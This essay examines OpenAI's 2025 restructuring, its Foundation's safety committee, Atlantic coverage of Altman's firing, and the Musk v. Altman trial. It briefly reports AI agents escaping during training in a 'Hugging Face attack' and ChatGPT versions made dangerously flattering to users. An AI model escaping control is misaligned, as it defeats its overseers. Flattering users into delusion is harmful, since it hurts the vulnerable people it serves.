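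It is hard to tell whether the Foundation got a fair price for the profit caps. Under the old terms it would have received little from a moderately successful OpenAI and nearly everything from one that made its investors extremely rich. It now has about a quarter of the company in either case. The warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, restores some of the lost upside, but OpenAI has not disclosed the number of shares or the details of the old caps. By December 2026 the Foundation was the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) had promised an initial $25 billion for health research and for technical work on making society resilient to AI. But the Foundation gave up its larger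 claim on the extreme profits that AGI might bring, which was the reason for having caps.

OpenAI accepted the safety conditions in return for the states' agreement not to object. The main ones appear in a memorandum that it signed with the California Attorney General (2025):

- On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
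- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt the release of a model, even one that falls within OpenAI's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair, at first Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board but may attend all its meetings and see its information.
- Within a year, a second Foundation director must also stay off the PBC's board.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission or a reduction in its own rights over the board.
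- The PBC must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

Delaware obtained similar commitments. California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose.

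The Atlantic appears to have published no article on the October settlement, so Hao's and Wong's pieces remain its main commentary on the restructuring. The outcome Hao expected in September 2024 did not happen in law, because the nonprofit still appoints the directors of the business. Wong's argument fits the financial outcome well but is hard to reconcile with the safety conditions.

### Whether the control is nominal

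The most serious doubt about the Foundation's control comes from the overlap between its board and the PBC's. In October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, sat on both. OpenAI said the overlap would avoid "fragmented governance," but it also means that the Foundation's directors would mostly have to discipline themselves. Not For Private Gain argued that if they became loyal mainly to the company, their power to hire and fire its directors would be "effectively meaningless." As a remedy, the agreement provides for annual training on their duties to each board, which seems weak for such a large conflict of interest.

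In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory," saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Altman's firing is a partial counterexample, although he was reinstated.

Shareholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. While the Foundation keeps its stake, they would struggle to remove a director it supported. If each share carries one vote, the other shareholders hold 74% of the votes, and about nine-tenths of those would have to go against the director. The Foundation would have less protection if it sold shares or the company issued many new ones. Bracy's point about the Class N shares is therefore limited, because a Foundation with no other stock could still appoint directors but would find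 it harder to keep them in office.

The rule that puts the mission first is also narrower than before. It covers safety and security but not, for example, lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests might conflict with the public's. AGI is no longer reserved for the nonprofit to govern, or excluded from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. The warrant may create another problem by rewarding the Foundation for rapid growth at a company whose releases the Foundation may need to delay.

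The argument for taking the conditions seriously is that state officials can enforce them. A mission statement proves little by itself. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind and Anthropic also claim to benefit humanity. But OpenAI also has a signed agreement with California that neither side can end alone, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes over it. If the Foundation's directors let commercial pressure override safety, the attorneys general can challenge them for breaching their duty to the charity. The notice requirement is weaker, since it gives California time to object but no veto.

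Even Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring and still considered the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, called the terms "a substantial improvement" on the December plan. It also thought the states might supervise OpenAI more closely than before, even though the nonprofit now controls less of the business. The states used to have broad powers they could choose to use, and now have specific promises to check and regular meetings at which to ask about them.

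The first year gave both sides some evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI met the requirement for a second separate director by appointing Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, to the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card* called this the bare minimum, done about six weeks before the deadline and soon after the Hugging Face attack became public. The criticism was fair about the numbers, because two bank executives had joined both boards in July, and nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now sat on both. But Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director with relevant expertise, and Christiano fits that description whatever OpenAI's motive was.

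The Hugging Face attack is a harder test. Shortly beforehand, OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on the risks of advanced models, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation. The committee's best-known power, to halt releases, would have been of little use because the agents escaped during training. Preventing such an incident depends on the committee's broader authority to oversee how OpenAI develops models, and a few part-time directors would need staff and outside experts to use it well. The California agreement does not require the committee to publish its decisions, so unless OpenAI volunteers them, outsiders have little way of knowing whether the committee has ever overruled the company.

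## New accounts of the firing and the trial over OpenAI's mission, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, the month OpenAI agreed to leave its nonprofit in control, The Atlantic returned to the causes of Altman's firing with "What Really Happened When OpenAI Turned on Sam Altman", which Karen Hao adapted from her book *Empire of AI*. The article drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives, compared with ten for her November 2023 article. A year later, several people involved in the firing testified in Musk v. Altman, a federal lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying the charity he had helped them found. Their testimony supports parts of Hao's account. The trial did not settle what OpenAI owed to its mission, because Musk lost on the ground that he had sued too late.

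### Hao's second account of the firing

According to Hao's article, Ilya Sutskever believed by the summer of 2023 that AGI was imminent. He had spent most of his career making AI more capable and now gave half his time to safety. In passages quoted by Slashdot, he told a group of new researchers that OpenAI would "definitely" build a bunker before it released AGI, because governments would want the technology and the scientists would need protection. Two other sources told Hao that he often mentioned the bunker. In Fortune, Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) repeated one researcher's remark that Sutskever was among those who thought AGI would bring about "a rapture."

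Sutskever's worries about Altman explain the firing better than the bunker in the headline does. According to people familiar with his thinking, by the middle of 2023 he doubted that OpenAI could keep up its technical progress, or that it could handle AGI responsibly with Altman in charge. He thought Altman's behavior was slowing research and ruining the company's chances of making sound decisions about safety. He told three other directors that he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI."

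Mira Murati had similar doubts. Hao quoted her as saying she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI." Accounts differ on whom she told. Nolan (2025), in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, wrote that, in Hao's account, Murati said this to staff. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an account by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal in which Murati raised her doubts with directors.

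The directors already had their own reasons to distrust Altman. They had discovered that he "had not been forthcoming with them about a range of issues," including a breach of procedure at the Deployment Safety Board, the joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed new models before release. Hagey describes two problems with safety reviews. Altman said the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 when it had approved only one, and GPT-4 was tested in India without approval. The India test may be the breach that Hao meant. The two journalists probably shared some sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent investigations would be, but it still makes the general picture more likely to be right.

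Sutskever lost his nerve quickly. Once OpenAI looked likely to fall apart, he began pleading with the other directors to reconsider.

### How the explanation changed

In 2023, Hao and Warzel described a struggle between a commercial camp and a cautious one, with Sutskever on the cautious side. The 2025 article makes him much harder to place. People around him thought he was "both boomer and doomer," and he complained that Altman was holding research back, which would not have bothered someone who only wanted OpenAI to slow down. The division inside the company was real, but in the 2025 account the directors acted mainly because of Altman's behavior.

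This version fits WilmerHale's finding of a breakdown in trust better than the old one, because Sutskever's complaint about pace is now that OpenAI was moving too slowly. His views on safety are harder to reconcile with the review. In its summary, OpenAI denies that concerns about "product safety" led to the decision, but Sutskever had told directors that Altman should not control AGI. The denial may be literally correct, because AGI was not a product and did not exist, but few readers would guess from the summary that a director who voted to fire Altman had been worried about safety.

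There is apparently no full WilmerHale report that could resolve this. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker in April 2026, said in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth* that the firm gave its findings only in oral briefings, and that all that came out of the review was OpenAI's press release of about 800 words. According to Tech Brew, insiders said in the same investigation that OpenAI's charter no longer guided the company's behavior, which supports Hao's view of what followed.

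Hao herself concluded that "the altruistic OpenAI is gone, if it ever existed." Part of her evidence was that OpenAI had stopped sharing meaningful technical details about its models, which she thought had changed what the rest of the industry considered normal. That is a fair criticism of a company with "open" in its name, although OpenAI could reply that publishing the details of a dangerous model would not be altruistic either. She also cited doubts about whether generative AI makes most workers more productive. Those doubts have little to do with altruism, since a company's motives don't determine whether its products are useful.

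She also suggested that in November 2023 OpenAI "might have taken a path away from aggressive commercialization and Altman." This is the least convincing part of her argument. She describes Sutskever as wanting faster research, which would have required more chips and more investor money. The board could remove Altman, but nothing in her account suggests that it knew how to keep the staff or pay for the computing without him.

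### Wong on OpenAI as a competitor

Hao had judged OpenAI by its promises, but Matteo Wong's "OpenAI Is in Trouble," from December 2025, compared it with its competitors. Google had released Gemini 3 in mid-November, and it appeared to beat OpenAI's best model easily on the evaluations Google shared. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, had used ChatGPT daily for three years and announced that he was switching. Altman reportedly declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Wong thought Google's bigger advantage was that it could put Gemini into at least seven products with two billion users each. He acknowledged that OpenAI had seemed to fall behind before and had recovered.

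The article came out about six weeks after the restructuring but did not mention the nonprofit or the mission. It discussed safety only in terms of harm to users. Wong cited a New York Times investigation that found OpenAI had considered user engagement and retention when updating ChatGPT. He wrote that this may have made some versions dangerously flattering, and that OpenAI faced lawsuits over claims that the chatbot had fed delusions and in some cases contributed to suicides. OpenAI denied the allegations in the first such suit and was reviewing the newer ones.

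Flattery that harms users looks like the kind of problem the Foundation's safety committee should examine, but Wong did not ask what the committee had done. He observed that OpenAI's new shopping features, web browser, social-media app and group chats were "not exactly steps on the road to digital superintelligence." Since OpenAI had justified its restructuring by citing the cost of AGI, it matters if much of its effort was going into ordinary consumer products, though the company could answer that those products help pay for the research.

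### Musk's case and Wong's report from the trial

Musk v. Altman went to trial in Oakland, California, on April 27, 2026. Musk had donated to OpenAI, and he said that Altman and Greg Brockman had promised it would remain a nonprofit. His original complaint contained 26 claims. According to AI Law Wiki, he dropped the fraud claims just before the trial, which left two:

- breach of charitable trust, the claim that the founders took assets meant for a charitable purpose and used them for something else
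- unjust enrichment, the claim that they profited unfairly from his donations

The jury was only advisory, and the final decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers.

The remedies Musk sought would have undone the October 2025 restructuring. He wanted the company to become a nonprofit again, Altman to leave the board, and some $150 billion in "ill-gotten gains" to go to OpenAI's charitable trust, according to Wong's Atlantic report on the trial's opening, which the blogger Gruber (2026) quoted at length. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* put the amount at tens of billions of dollars, and Fortune (2026) called it unspecified. None of these accounts reports that Musk sought the money for himself. But he owned a rival company, xAI, and OpenAI argued that the suit was mainly an attempt to damage a competitor.

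Wong found Musk's argument "confusing." Many critics agreed with Musk that OpenAI had abandoned its original mission, but he himself seemed to have insisted that it could not keep up as a nonprofit. In early 2018 he had written to OpenAI's leaders that merging with Tesla, his car company, was the only way to compete with Google. He had also started xAI as a for-profit business before he sued. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury the lawsuit was "a pageant of hypocrisy." Outside legal experts thought Musk was unlikely to get much of what he wanted.

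Hypocrisy alone would not defeat Musk's claim, because a charity's assets have to serve its purpose whatever its donors are like. The 2018 email did more damage, because his case depended on a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and it is hard to believe he was relying on that promise while proposing to fold the organization into a car company. The email also gives some support to Hao's "if it ever existed," since one of the founders was looking for a commercial way out little more than two years after OpenAI began.

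Wong also wrote that the trial made the AI boom seem "sordid and small." Altman had written in a sworn deposition that Musk used to complain about not getting enough credit for OpenAI's success and took offense at being left out of an anniversary photo. Musk had said he would drop the suit if OpenAI renamed itself "ClosedAI," and during jury selection he repeatedly called his co-founder "Scam Altman" online. The judge asked both men to limit their posting. Commenting on Wong's report, Gruber called it all "petty and spiteful," though he added that the future of the biggest start-up in history was at stake.

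Wong's description of the courtroom is vivid, and it supports Hao's earlier complaint that a very small group of people was deciding the future of AI. But Wong wrote it as the trial opened, before the witnesses who knew most about OpenAI's governance had testified. Their evidence was a better reason to follow the trial than the anniversary photo.

### Murati's testimony

In a video deposition played in court in early May, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (The Verge, 2026). When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No." After speaking with Altman, she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as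 GPT-4 Turbo, citing The New Yorker.

Hao had written that Altman, shortly before his firing, was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency." Murati, a senior executive at the time, gave a specific example in her testimony, and Futurism's *Under Oath* points out that she was speaking under threat of perjury. But this is one person's account, and by 2026 Murati was running a rival AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. She or people close to her may also have been among Hao's sources, in which case her testimony mostly repeats Hao's evidence.

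Murati's testimony also covers less than Hao's article and does not confirm the breach Hao described. Murati said Altman told her something false, whereas in Hao's account he failed to tell the directors something. Her testimony also does not establish why he made the false statement. He could have misunderstood the lawyers, although it would also be a problem if a chief executive were careless about which models need a safety review.

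Murati said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related." She said she had a very hard job and wanted him to "lead with clarity, and not undermine my ability to do my job." This criticism sounds narrower than the remark about AGI that Hao quoted, though Murati could easily hold both views. It is another reason to doubt the story of two camps, because it does not depend on any view about how dangerous AI is or how fast it should advance.

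The jury also heard from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had left the board when Altman returned. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing, which fits Hao's description of a gradual loss of faith. His doubts would then have begun around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the older explanation, that the product's success divided the company, may still be partly right.

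Murati by many accounts played an integral part in the events leading up to the firing, but that weekend she seemed to switch to Altman's side almost immediately, according to another report from The Verge (2026). The two exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours. When Altman asked whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she answered, "Sam this is very bad," which became a popular internet joke.

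In a less famous but more revealing part of the exchange, Altman told Murati that the director Adam D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a "configuration," and that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo it "doesn't work." If Altman's description was accurate, Nadella was helping him reject terms that a director was trying to negotiate, even though Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI. This is much better evidence than Warzel had in November 2023 for his argument that Microsoft's money gave it power over the outcome.

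### The verdict

On May 18 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. The time limit for such a claim generally starts when the person suing knows, or should know, about the harm. OpenAI had set up its capped-profit company in 2019, and Musk filed this case in 2024. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) called the trial's ending anticlimactic.

The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI kept to its mission, whether Altman and Brockman promised to keep it a nonprofit, and whether they broke that promise. An appeal would have to overcome the time limit before the court could consider those questions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, however, have authority over the charity that never depended on Musk's donations or on when he sued.

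According to Axios, the trial exposed an industry driven by the same power struggles and profit motives that its leaders once warned about. O'Brien (2026) noted in the Associated Press article *Could anything but profit steer AI?* that Musk and Altman at least agreed that building AI would take enormous amounts of money. That agreement weakened the trial as a test of the nonprofit idea, because neither man was arguing that a charity living on donations could have built AGI.

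### The postponed share offering

A victory for Musk could have wrecked OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public. Three weeks after the verdict, Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026) reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic* that the company had confidentially filed for an initial public offering. But in September, Altman ruled out going public in 2026. He said OpenAI had a lot to do first, including "meeting this moment of what is going to be required for safety and alignment," according to Ma (2026) in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*.

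Altman put off a very large sale of stock and gave safety as the reason. If he meant it, the delay counts against Hao's claim that the altruistic OpenAI is gone. But he spoke as public fear of an AI catastrophe was rising (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*), which is a poor time to sell shares in an AI company whatever its motives. He had also told The New Yorker in the spring that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff."

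The postponement also puts off any dilution of the Foundation's stake, and with it any weakening of the Foundation's hold on the company's board.
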